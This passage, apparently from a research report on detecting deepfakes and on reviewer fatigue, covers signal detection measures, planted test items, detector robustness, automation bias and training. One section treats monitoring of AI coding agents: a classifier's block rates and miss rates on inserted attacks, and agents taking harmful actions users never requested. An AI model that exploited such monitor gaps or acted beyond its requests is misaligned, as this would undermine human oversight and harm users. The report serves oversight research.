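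Planting fakes makes this feasible. A moderator who watches 300 clips an hour, 3% of them planted fakes, sees nine fakes in the first hour of her shift and nine in the last. She would reach 200 per period in about 22 shifts, and ten moderators together would need three. But the formula treats all answers as independent, and some fakes are much harder to spot than others, just as some reviewers are much harder to fool, so a cautious team would collect more than 200.

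Detecting smaller declines takes far more items. A fall in hits from 73% to 69%, the size predicted earlier from the mammogram specialists' change of criterion, would take about 2,000 fakes per period to detect. The matching fall in false alarms, from 28% to 24%, would take about 1,900 genuine clips, which the moderator watches in a little over six hours. A team that follows up its "fake" verdicts can therefore detect a stricter criterion from its false alarms long before it can detect the fall in hits.

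The decline is harder to measure in a finance department, because no clerk can take 200 test calls. If each of 50 clerks received one cloned-voice call a month, with half the calls in the morning and half in the afternoon, the department would need eight months to detect a fall in accuracy from 73% to 60%. It would still learn almost nothing about any individual clerk.

A simple average of everyone's d′ gives a clerk with five test calls as much weight as one with fifty. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* points out this problem and the difficulty of including response times in such averages. It also notes that the standard signal detection model is equivalent to a probit regression, which predicts z of the chance of answering "fake". A team can fit one regression to all the answers, using as predictors whether the item was fake, whether it came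 late, and the product of the two. The product's coefficient is the change in d′ for late items. A multilevel version also lets sensitivity and criterion differ between people.

### Confidence ratings

Reviewers can supply more information per clip by saying how sure they are. Broadbent and Gregory used this method in their 1965 vigilance experiments, according to Klein and Feltmate. Observers answered "yes" or "no" to each flash of light and said whether they were sure.

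Four possible answers give three pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. The analyst first counts only "surely fake" as a report of a fake, then adds "probably fake", and then "probably real". The table shows the rates this might give for the moderator with a d′ of 1.20, with hits before the slash and false alarms after it. In the last column, she rates 18% of clips "surely real" without looking at them.

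| Answers counted as reports | Early | Late, higher criterion | Late, 18% of clips unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Surely fake" | 47% / 10% | 33% / 5% | 38% / 8% |
| "Probably fake" as well | 73% / 28% | 60% / 17% | 60% / 23% |
| "Probably real" as well | 88% / 50% | 80% / 36% | 73% / 41% |
| d′ from each row in turn | 1.20, 1.20, 1.20 | 1.20, 1.20, 1.20 | 1.10, 0.99, 0.83 |

Plotting hits against false alarms gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC used earlier. A moderator who becomes stricter moves down the same curve, while one who loses sensitivity moves to a lower curve. Ratings also help when false-alarm rates are very low, because someone who reports none of 200 genuine clips may still rate a few of them only "probably real".

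Overconfidence, like that of the code reviewers who missed silent defects, does little harm here because the method uses ratings only to rank answers. A moderator who says "surely" too readily shifts the points along the curve without lowering it. Her ratings must still bear some relation to what she saw.

Analysts can also use ratings to test whether the evidence curves for fake and genuine items are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that when the hit rates are plotted against the false-alarm rates, both as z-scores, the slope of the line is the width of the genuine curve divided by the width of the fake curve, so equal widths give a slope of 1.

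In baggage screening the slope is well below 1. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, estimated it at 0.65 from 71 professional screeners, who searched X-ray images with threats in 12.5% of bags on one day and 50% on another. Judged by d′, they were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones when threats were rarer, which she considers implausible. She therefore recommends dₐ, a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths. With slope s,

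dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Applying a slope of 0.65 to the reviewer with 20 fakes and 200 genuine clips changes the diagnosis. Her sensitivity now falls from 2.48 to 2.17, so part of the decline may be a real loss of discrimination. The slope for luggage should not be used to judge deepfakes, but a team that doesn't measure its own slope is assuming a value of 1. Unread clips also lower the slope, to about 0.77 in the last column of the table above, so a change in slope between early and late measurements may be a sign of lapses.

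### Test items that nobody awake should miss

A more direct test for lapses uses items so obvious that an attentive reviewer would always get them right. They could include a face swap that slides off the head, and an unremarkable clip that the reviewer's own colleagues filmed in the office. Let m be the share of obvious fakes that she passes and f the share of obviously genuine clips that she reports. If she makes these errors only when she isn't looking, her lapse rate is

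λ = m + f

and her hit rate on the clips she did look at is (H − f)/(1 − λ). The same formula with F in place of H gives her false-alarm rate.

Obvious items can distinguish the moderator who answered 57% of clips at random from the one who had lost sensitivity, even though the two had almost the same hit and false-alarm rates. The moderator who guessed would get 28.5% of both the obvious fakes and the obvious real clips wrong, while the one who had lost sensitivity would get nearly all of them right. Applying the formulas to the guessing moderator's 60% hit rate and 40.6% false-alarm rate then recovers her morning rates of 73% and 28%, which shows that her ability to detect fakes had not declined.

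Estimating the lapse rate takes a fair number of obvious fakes. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of them through inattention, and it takes about 60 without a miss to bring that limit down to 5%. The lapse rate may also be higher on ordinary clips, since an obvious flaw, such as a face sliding off a head, could catch the attention of a distracted reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest some signs that a team can track without planting anything, such as shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate, or reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous. The mammogram specialists, for example, sped up without detecting significantly fewer cancers.

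### What airports have learned

Airports plant test items through threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the accuracy of threat image projection. It covers 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The study measured reliability, the share of the variance in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, took an average of 125 projected threats per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences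 for the person, took 214, and 0.9 took 481.

A moderator who sees nine planted fakes an hour would reach 214 in about three working days. But these figures apply to a person's average hit rate. Measuring how much she declines during a shift takes many more items, because the decline is the difference between two scores and contains the errors of both. A team can usually measure its collective decline well before it can fairly say which members tire fastest.

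Screeners' scores on projected threats do predict how well they detect real objects. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual weapons or dummy bombs through security. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on projected threats. However, screeners found only 79% of the real objects, a lower rate than for projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who catches 90% of projected threats would catch 90% of actual ones.

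They could not distinguish sensitivity from criterion in their data because the system stored only total counts of rejected bags, and many rejections were for oversized liquids or laptops left inside. A content platform can do this more easily if it asks moderators to record "AI-generated" and "breaks another rule" as separate answers.

Airports have also used projected threats to look for declines over a session. In a four-month field study in Buser's thesis, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they handled many images per minute. They also sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on, which suggests a stricter criterion. Time on task, workload, time of day and date together explained 1.8% of the variation in hits, while differences between screeners explained 9.9%. A team average could therefore hide a few people who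 need a different schedule.

Airports hope projection will improve detection as well as measure it, by making threats less rare and giving screeners feedback. The evidence is indirect. In Buser's laboratory experiment, screeners had more hits and more false alarms when threats were more common, as they would if they had lowered their criterion for reporting a threat. At the airport, hit rates on projected threats rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. Neither study compared screeners with and without projection.

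### How planted items can mislead

Some planted items look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic because the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere they thought no terrorist would put it. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners rated 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray as unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected into bags.

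Screeners could then start looking for bad projections instead of bombs. Deepfake reviewers could likewise start looking for signs of a test file if all the test fakes came from one generator or were sharper than everything else in the queue. A team can reduce this risk by using several current generators and sending the files through the same apps and compression as ordinary uploads. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against removing every threat from the trays, because screeners might stop paying attention to the trays.

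Test items can be too easy or too hard to measure a decline. When hit rates at the airport approached 90%, the scores bunched together and reliability fell, so that by the last half-year no screener had seen enough projected threats for a reliability of 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images first. Fakes that nobody can detect can't show a loss of sensitivity either, because reviewers had none to begin with. Replacing items also makes this year's hit rate hard to compare with last year's, unless some of the old items stay in use with new reviewers.

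Planting also makes fakes more common. If one clip in 1,000 is fake and the team plants fakes in another 3%, fakes become about 30 times as common. Reviewers who notice this will probably lower their criterion, so the measured hit rate will apply only while the team keeps planting fakes. To measure this effect, the team could change the planting rate in randomly chosen weeks and compare false alarms on ordinary clips, which it can measure with or without planted fakes.

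Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who reports a bag and learns that it contained no projected threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A moderator who reports a real deepfake and then sees "this was not a test" could make the same mistake. Holding the results back until the end of the shift would avoid this, but she would lose the immediate feedback that may help keep her attentive.

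Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A moderator whose bonus depends on catching test items has good reason to learn what those items look like, so the team also needs an occasional covert test, in which someone submits a new fake through the public upload page like any other clip.

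## Help from detection software when conditions are poor

Software could help a team whose detection rate falls during a shift, because it applies the same threshold to the thousandth clip as to the first. But compression could harm software's detection as much as people's, or more, because it removes detail from the file itself, and many detectors rely on fine traces that people never see.

### Detectors on compressed and shrunken files

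In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) generated videos of people with recent open-source models. They tested 15 detectors on real and fake videos compressed in the same way. The detectors had an average AUC of 68% on lossless files. Heavy compression, at a constant rate factor of 40, lowered the average to 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

Josephs and colleagues used the same setting to degrade their clips, and people's d′ fell from 1.29 to about 0.65. That is equivalent to a fall in AUC from about 82% to 68%, a loss of about 14 points, compared with about 23 for the software. The comparison is rough because the two studies used very different fakes.

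Most of the 15 detectors had been trained on older face swaps. When Leotta and colleagues trained nine of them further on the new videos, seven reached an AUC of at least 96%, but the researchers reported this result only for uncompressed files.

Detectors can withstand compression in some tests. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a fairly simple detector kept an AUC of about 96% under heavy compression on FaceForensics++, an older collection of manipulated faces. In *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), training on clean and degraded copies of the same images raised accuracy under JPEG compression by 15.7 to 17.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.9 points.

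A detector may work well under one kind of damage and fail under another. Three image detectors in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) averaged between 90.6% and 92.1% accuracy over 14 degraded settings, but the best of them fell behind the others under the heaviest compression and shrinking. The detector proposed in *AIGI-26* (2026) handled moderate compression, but a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel cut its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and one of two pixels left it near chance. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) describes a video detector whose AUC fell only from 0.855 to 0.842 under compression. But in a pilot with 32 pairs of videos, the AUC of its motion-analysis component fell from 0.84 to 0.50 when the frame rate dropped from 30 to 10 per second.

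Some tests even seem to show that compression helps software. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025), who both work for Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, tested six open-source detectors on swapped faces. On one set of fakes, the best detector's AUC fell from 95.5% to 85.5% with moderate JPEG compression, and to 38.6% when the images were shrunk to 128 pixels. Another detector's AUC rose from 79.7% to 88.1% with compression.

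But they degraded only the fakes. A detector that treats compression as a sign of fakery would do well on this test but wrongly flag genuine photographs compressed by a messaging app. The 38.6% is also hard to interpret, because it comes from comparing small fakes with full-size genuine pictures. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a related flaw in a collection that stores its real images as JPEG files and its fakes as PNG files. One detector's AUC seemed to rise by 0.022 under compression, but the gain halved when the researchers re-encoded both kinds of image the same way.

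### Software that starts answering "real"

A moderator needs to know which mistakes a detector makes, as well as how much accuracy it loses. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) imitated what happens to a clip as people share it. They took 150 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, along with fakes that nine generators made from the same first frames. They then re-encoded every video, halved its width and height, reduced it to eight frames per second and added a news-style badge.

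The table shows the average results for two multimodal language models trained to detect AI video, one of them in four configurations. Some of the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracy.

| Version of the clips | Fakes caught | Genuine clips reported |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 27% |
| Re-encoded | 29.9% | 21% |
| Re-encoded, with news badge | 14.0% | 12% |
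| All four changes | 1.4% | 7% |

With all four changes, the software caught almost no fakes and flagged genuine clips as fake more often than it flagged actual fakes. Its criterion (c) rose from about 0.4 to 1.8, meaning it became less likely to label a clip fake. People who watched degraded video in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues shifted the other way and flagged more genuine clips as fake. If a moderator becomes reluctant to answer "fake" late in her shift, these detectors would not offset that reluctance on shared clips, because they also label fewer clips fake.

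The badge did much of this without touching the scene underneath. A forger can add one in seconds.

### Two hundred people and 95 detectors

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, made the most direct comparison of people and software on poor footage. They got the idea after a judge asked them for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. The camera moved, his face was often small or partly hidden, and the detectors missed the fakes.

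The researchers then asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and swapped faces in the recordings with publicly available tools. One hundred people each judged 60 of the resulting 1,000 phone videos, half of them fake. Another hundred each judged 60 videos from DF40, a standard collection of better-framed YouTube footage. The researchers also trained 32 detector designs on each of three collections, which gave them 95 detectors after they excluded one incompatible version.

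| Who judged | DF40 videos | Phone videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Several people pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All detectors pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Both pools combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Buying one of the better detectors would not have helped an organisation much with the phone videos. The detectors' scores had a standard deviation of only 4.3 percentage points, so a detector two standard deviations above average would have scored about 62%.

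People and software also made different mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues examined videos that one pool, human or software, got confidently wrong and the other did not. Among the phone videos, the people's eight confident mistakes were all fakes they had accepted, while the software's seven were all genuine videos it had flagged. If half the scored videos were fake, the published accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed fakes with false alarms) imply that the software pool flagged about 85% of the fake phone videos and 63% of the genuine ones. By the same calculation, the human pool flagged about 90% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine videos.

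The combined verdict weighted the people's pool and the software's pool equally. This improved accuracy on the DF40 videos, where the two pools were about equally good. On the phone videos it did not improve accuracy, but it removed the last confident errors, which had made up 1% of the people's pooled verdicts. Averaging would tend to remove such errors anyway. If the people put the chance that a fake is genuine at 75%, the software's estimate must be at least 65% for the average to reach 70%, the researchers' threshold for a confident error.

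The researchers also report that no video fooled both pools badly, and they take this as evidence that the errors are independent. But with only eight failures in one pool and seven in the other among several hundred videos, an overlap was very unlikely even if the errors were moderately related. A study by Liang and colleagues suggests that a good enough fake can be hard for both people and software. They found 633 fake crisis clips that all five assigned reviewers had called real. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still caught 34% of these, compared with 50% of fakes in general from the same mix of generators.

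People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right than the software's was. On the phone videos, people's confidence averaged 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, while the software's averaged 82% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. A person who reviewed only the clips the software was unsure about would therefore miss many of the software's errors. But these people were rested and judged an even mix of real and fake videos, and nobody has repeated the comparison with people at the end of a shift.

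### Exaggerating the flaws

Even an accurate detector helps only if the person acts on its output. Josephs and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people working with a 90% accurate model reached only 63% accuracy. In another, people who saw a model's prediction adjusted their answers 24% of the time and changed their minds 12% of the time.

The researchers devised an alternative to a written verdict, which was to make the fake look worse. One program marks where in the picture it finds likely flaws, and a second exaggerates the movement there so that the face ripples and warps. The researchers repeated their five viewing conditions with new participants and applied this treatment to every fake.

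| Condition | Hits, ordinary fakes | Hits, exaggerated flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 95.1% |
| 20% fakes | 54.8% | 94.9% |
| Two-second clips | 65.2% | 94.4% |
| Degraded video | 65.5% | 93.2% |
| Digit counting | 67.4% | 92.6% |

The benefit was greatest when fakes were rare. A viewer with a high criterion still reports a face that visibly melts.

In a second experiment, participants rated a video, saw either a written verdict or the exaggerated version, and could then change their rating. They changed it more often after seeing the exaggerated version, and their final ratings of the harder fakes were more accurate. Even so, final accuracy with this help was only 64.4%. The procedure may explain why this was so far below the 95% hit rate. In the first experiment, people got feedback after every clip and quickly learned that a rippling face meant a fake, whereas in the second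 they went back to the ordinary video before giving their final answer. The second experiment also deliberately included difficult fakes.

In both experiments, the researchers assumed perfect detection. They distorted all of the fakes and none of the genuine videos, and took the written verdicts from the true labels. In practice, software can exaggerate flaws only in the fakes it finds. If it finds 46% of them, as the detectors in the crisis study did with the original clips, and viewers judge the rest as they judged ordinary degraded video, viewers would catch about 78% of the fakes. If it finds 1.4%, they would catch about 66%, almost the same as with no help.

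People who get used to rippling fakes could easily do worse than that, because they may take a steady face as proof that a clip is genuine. How much a steady face should reassure them depends on how often the software leaves fakes and genuine clips unflagged. On the original crisis clips, it left 54% of fakes and 73% of genuine clips unflagged, so a steady face lowers the odds of a fake by about a quarter. After all four changes, it left 99% of fakes and 93% of genuine clips unflagged, so a steady face is no reassurance. Josephs and colleagues also worry that people who see only distorted fakes may never learn to notice the subtler flaws in undistorted ones.

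They also found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to revise it, regardless of how accurate they were. People with insomnia were unusually confident in their mistakes when matching faces, so some tired reviewers may be the least willing to take correct advice, though no one has tested this.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the opposite problem. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists scored mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

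| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare simulated readings with right suggestions to those with wrong ones, and include no unaided readings. They therefore overstate the harm a wrong suggestion does, because part of the gap comes from right suggestions that helped. They still show that experience gave only partial protection. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

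Detection software can be worth having even if its bad advice is very harmful, as long as that advice is rare enough. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support. With AI support, specialists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and did 44% less reading. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers were not found by being more willing to flag mammograms as suspicious.

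Detection software that worked in testing is much more likely to give wrong advice on social network clips than on mammograms, because mammograms come from standard machines with controlled image quality.

### Do tired or hurried people lean on the machine more?

Up to a point, they should. By the formula for the best criterion, a flag from software that flags a share s of fakes and r of genuine clips should lower a viewer's criterion by

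ln(s/r) / d′

If software flags 80% of fakes and 20% of genuine clips, a flag should lower a viewer's threshold for calling a clip fake by 1.16 standard deviations when her d′, a measure of how well she tells fakes from genuine clips, is 1.2, and by 2.13 when it has dropped to 0.65. These figures assume that the software's errors are unrelated to hers. A viewer whose detection has worsened should rely more on the software if it is still as accurate as before. If a poor picture has also made the software less accurate and nobody has told her, she may rely on it too much.

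Hurried people seem to rely on software somewhat more, but they don't seem to judge its advice any better. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), their reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These are simple averages of 280 estimates each, so the difference may be partly chance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people worse at adopting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice, and slightly lowered their accuracy. By contrast, putting their pay at risk made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice.

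The best evidence on tired people comes from Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. They kept 36 military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and had them search sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. Participants did one session unaided while alert, and three with software that highlighted likely targets but made mistakes. As they grew more tired, their detection stayed stable in the aided sessions, but they trusted the software less and became worse at telling which of their own answers were right.

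This result is encouraging for the software, since sleep loss normally makes people worse at monitoring. But Smith and colleagues didn't test tired participants without the highlighting, so nobody knows whether their performance would have dropped without it. The fall in trust doesn't support the idea that exhaustion makes people defer to machines, and it may have come from repeated exposure to the software's false alarms rather than from tiredness. None of these three experiments involved AI-generated fakes.

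### Automated review of agent actions

Software has a clearer advantage in checking the actions of AI agents, where the evidence is text that no phone camera or messaging app has degraded. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems other than the user's. Anthropic ran it on the 1,053 dangerous commands that its paid testers had seen. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), compared with 13.6% for the testers, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

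The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would therefore have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. This would have raised the share blocked by 0.6 percentage points but brought back all the prompts.

Anthropic was again evaluating its own product, on the kind of clearly dangerous commands it built the classifier to stop. The company gave no false-alarm rate either, and a program that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or dangerous, would have scored just as well. The classifier evidently doesn't block that many, because one customer, the payroll company Gusto, sees a block in only about 10% of sessions, but no one has published how many of those blocks were justified.

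Subtler attacks show the classifier's weaknesses more clearly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

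Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions flagged by a safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and the harm ratings came from a model.

The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous but does not assess the quality of the work. It would presumably let through the billing program that ignores refunds, since writing it destroys nothing. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These reviews would be rare enough for people to do properly, although in Yan's experiment people who saw fewer prompts did not examine them more closely.

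### When a second judge is worth having

Signal detection theory gives a rough answer to when software improves a person's verdicts. If the two make unrelated errors and the person gives each source of evidence the weight it deserves, their joint sensitivity is

d′ (joint) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

where d′₁ is the person's sensitivity and d′₂ the software's. If she gives them equal weight, it is only (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2. This is higher than her own d′ only if the software's d′ is more than about 41% of hers.

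The table applies these formulas to one average person and one average detector from the study by Postiglione and colleagues, and to an invented case of an exhausted reviewer with good software. It assumes equal numbers of real and fake items and no bias.

| Case | Person alone | Software alone | Ideal weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone videos | 78.4% | 53.7% | 78.6% | 73.3% |
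| DF40 videos | 74.3% | 61.0% | 76.1% | 74.5% |
| Exhausted reviewer, good software | 60% | 80% | 81.0% | 78.1% |

On phone videos, software adds almost nothing even for a person who uses it perfectly. She loses five points if she gives it the same weight as her own judgment, and would lose 25 if she always followed it. On the DF40 videos, the software can help a little and can't do much harm. The exhausted reviewer should mostly follow it, because her own judgment adds only one point.

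Software is therefore most useful when the person is impaired but the file is intact, as with a long shift, a distracting office or a long run of safe commands. When the file is degraded, both the person and the detector are likely to get worse, and if their errors are related, the joint verdict would be worse than the table suggests. A team can check which case applies by also running its planted test items through the detector, after the same compression, and calculating the detector's d′ separately for clean and degraded clips. The interface could then hide the verdict for types of clip where d′ is near zero, so that nobody takes the lack of a warning as evidence that a clip is genuine.

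## Breaks, training and second opinions

When a clip has been through several apps and detection software no longer gives useful verdicts, the moderator must rely on her own eyes. Her employer can let her rest, teach her what to look for, or also show the clip to a colleague, though none of these can restore what compression has removed from the file. Rest should mainly reduce lapses and lower a criterion that has risen. Training might raise her sensitivity, and a colleague may catch what she missed.

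### Breaks and rotation

In Mackworth's clock experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback restored detection, but urging people to be attentive did not. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment with shorter pauses, in which people watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As time went on without interruptions, they missed more of the clock's double steps and reacted more slowly to the light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both declines. Very short pauses may not be enough. In the experiment by Robison and colleagues, students got ten seconds after each block, and their performance still declined unless they also saw their scores.

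Encouraging people has not raised detection rates for deepfakes either, whether by teaching them about the harms of deepfakes or by offering them money, according to earlier research cited by Josephs and colleagues.

Breaks also seem to reset the criterion, since the mammogram specialists recalled more women after a break. If a break undid the shift calculated earlier for the moderator, her hit rate would return from 69% to 73% and her false-alarm rate from 24% to 28%. With one fake in a hundred clips, she would catch more fakes, but her overall accuracy would fall from about 76% to 72%.

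Under the European Union's detailed aviation security rules of 2015, people who screen cabin baggage should not normally review X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch, and must then stop reviewing them for at least ten minutes. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption. The case for exactly 20 minutes is weak, because screeners who could work for up to an hour caught just as many simulated threats. But those screeners could stop whenever they wanted, so the result doesn't show that people can do without breaks. A moderation team that copied the rule would need 50% more staff hours, unless moderators spent the ten minutes on other useful work.

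For people who oversee AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts that divide long-running tasks among several people, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They argue that these measures keep working as an overseer's judgement declines, because she doesn't have to notice that she is tired. This is an advantage because people are poor judges of how lost sleep affects them. But Mitchell and colleagues did not test these proposals.

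They also suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break. The error would have to be obvious. With ordinary test fakes, a fresh moderator who catches 73% and sees nine an hour would miss two or three an hour, and each miss would trigger a break even though she wasn't tired.

Breaks can't do much to prevent mistakes that people make from the start. Even if a break made one of Anthropic's late testers as good as an early one, she would still approve about 83% of dangerous commands.

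The only test of a break with AI-generated material was incidental to a study of training, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025). After judging 16 faces, 95 people received a training session, while the other 89 could take a five-minute coffee break instead. The second group's accuracy went from 68.1% to 68.3%. Judging 16 faces isn't very tiring, so there was probably no decline for the break to reverse. No one appears to have tested breaks on people who had judged fakes for hours.

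### More sensitive, or just more suspicious?

Rehman and colleagues taught people to examine a face region by region, looking for flaws such as unnatural skin, mismatched earrings and distorted backgrounds. Trained participants caught 79% of the synthetic faces, up from 57%, but they also called 37% of the real faces synthetic, up from 22%.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson on similar flaws. They compared trained and untrained groups of both ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The faces came from StyleGAN3, a successor to the generator in the University of Florida study. In the first row of the table, d′ and c are derived from the published rates. Gray and colleagues calculated the other d′ and c values.

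| Participants | Fakes caught, without and with training | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed faces, general public | 57%, 79% | 0.94, 1.15 | 0.30, −0.24 |
| StyleGAN3 faces, ordinary people | 31%, 51% | −0.49, −0.07 | 0.34, 0.00 |
| StyleGAN3 faces, super-recognisers | 41%, 64% | 0.02, 0.74 | 0.32, −0.02 |

The share of fakes caught rose by 20 to 23 percentage points in every row, but for different reasons. In the first row, the change in criterion alone would have produced nearly 90% of the gain, so the lesson acted much like a warning. In the other rows, sensitivity also rose.

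The first row also combines results for two types of generator. Rehman and colleagues used faces from an older type, of which people had caught only 25%, and from a diffusion model, the type behind many current image tools, of which they had caught 89%. Calculated separately, d′ rose from 0.10 to 0.67 after the lesson for the older type and stayed at about 2.0 for the diffusion model. Training may therefore have taught people to detect the harder faces better. The test included only four of these faces before the lesson and four after it, but the coffee drinkers saw the same images and did not improve on them.

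Before training, ordinary people in the second row had a negative d′, meaning they called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. They evidently saw some difference but misread it. Training raised their accuracy to chance level.

According to Dawel, Mah and colleagues, in *People can learn to spot AI faces*, AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People notice these qualities but often misread them, taking an odd-looking face for the fake one. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) made use of that misreading in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. At the Australian National University, 45 participants rated about 100 faces on the six qualities and learned which faces were AI-generated. The researchers left them to work out how the qualities related to whether a face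 was real.

Participants picked the AI face out of three unfamiliar faces 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. Guessing would give 33%. If participants had no preference for a position on the screen, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 1.65, by far the largest gain in any of these experiments. Greater suspicion can't explain the gain, because choosing one face out of three requires no criterion for calling a face fake. A separate test-retest study ruled out practice as the cause, and a team at the University of Victoria in Canada replicated the result. The result covers only one generator, StyleGAN3. ANU Reporter's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* reports that the researchers do not yet know whether the skill carries over to others.

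A broader comparison suggests that the benefit of training may not carry over easily. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* compared two kinds of training video among 524 people, each tested on faces from one of five generators. Some watched a general video about flaws, and others watched a shorter one about the generator they would be tested on. When judging one GPT-5 face at a time, people who watched the specific video improved from 82% correct to 94%, while those who watched the general one stayed at about 75%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, the general video lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%.

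General training also made people reject more real faces for three of the five generators, while specific training did not do this for any of them. A moderator seldom knows which generator made a face, but an employer could still use specific training when one generator is behind a current wave of fraud.

### Does training last?

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* retested 342 of its 524 participants five months after training, without showing them the lessons again. Across 20 combinations of generator, lesson and format, the changes from their scores just after training ranged from a fall of 7.3 percentage points to a rise of 6.4, and none was statistically significant.

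That is encouraging, but with about 34 people in each group, a five-point loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The retest also reused the images from the test just after training. Participants judged 20 new images too, and the researchers describe those results as similar but left them out of the formal comparison. There was no untrained group, so some of the original gain may have come from practice. A third of the participants did not return, and they may have been the ones who had forgotten most. Much of the benefit probably lasted, but the study doesn't show how much.

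Repeated items cause a bigger problem when people have heard the answers, as they had in the study by Hashmi and colleagues. The hit rate rose by ten percentage points on the second viewing of the first collection. Participants would have done just as well if they had learned nothing about deepfakes but remembered the answers for four of the 20 fakes. For the second collection, remembering five or six would have been enough.

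The false-alarm rate hardly changed, which doesn't quite fit this explanation, since people should have remembered some of the real videos too. Perhaps the fakes that fooled them were more memorable. Participants also changed their answers on 28% of the videos in the first collection and 33% in the second, sometimes from right to wrong, so they did not remember everything. Only a test with new videos could show whether they had learned a skill.

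### Training for worse conditions

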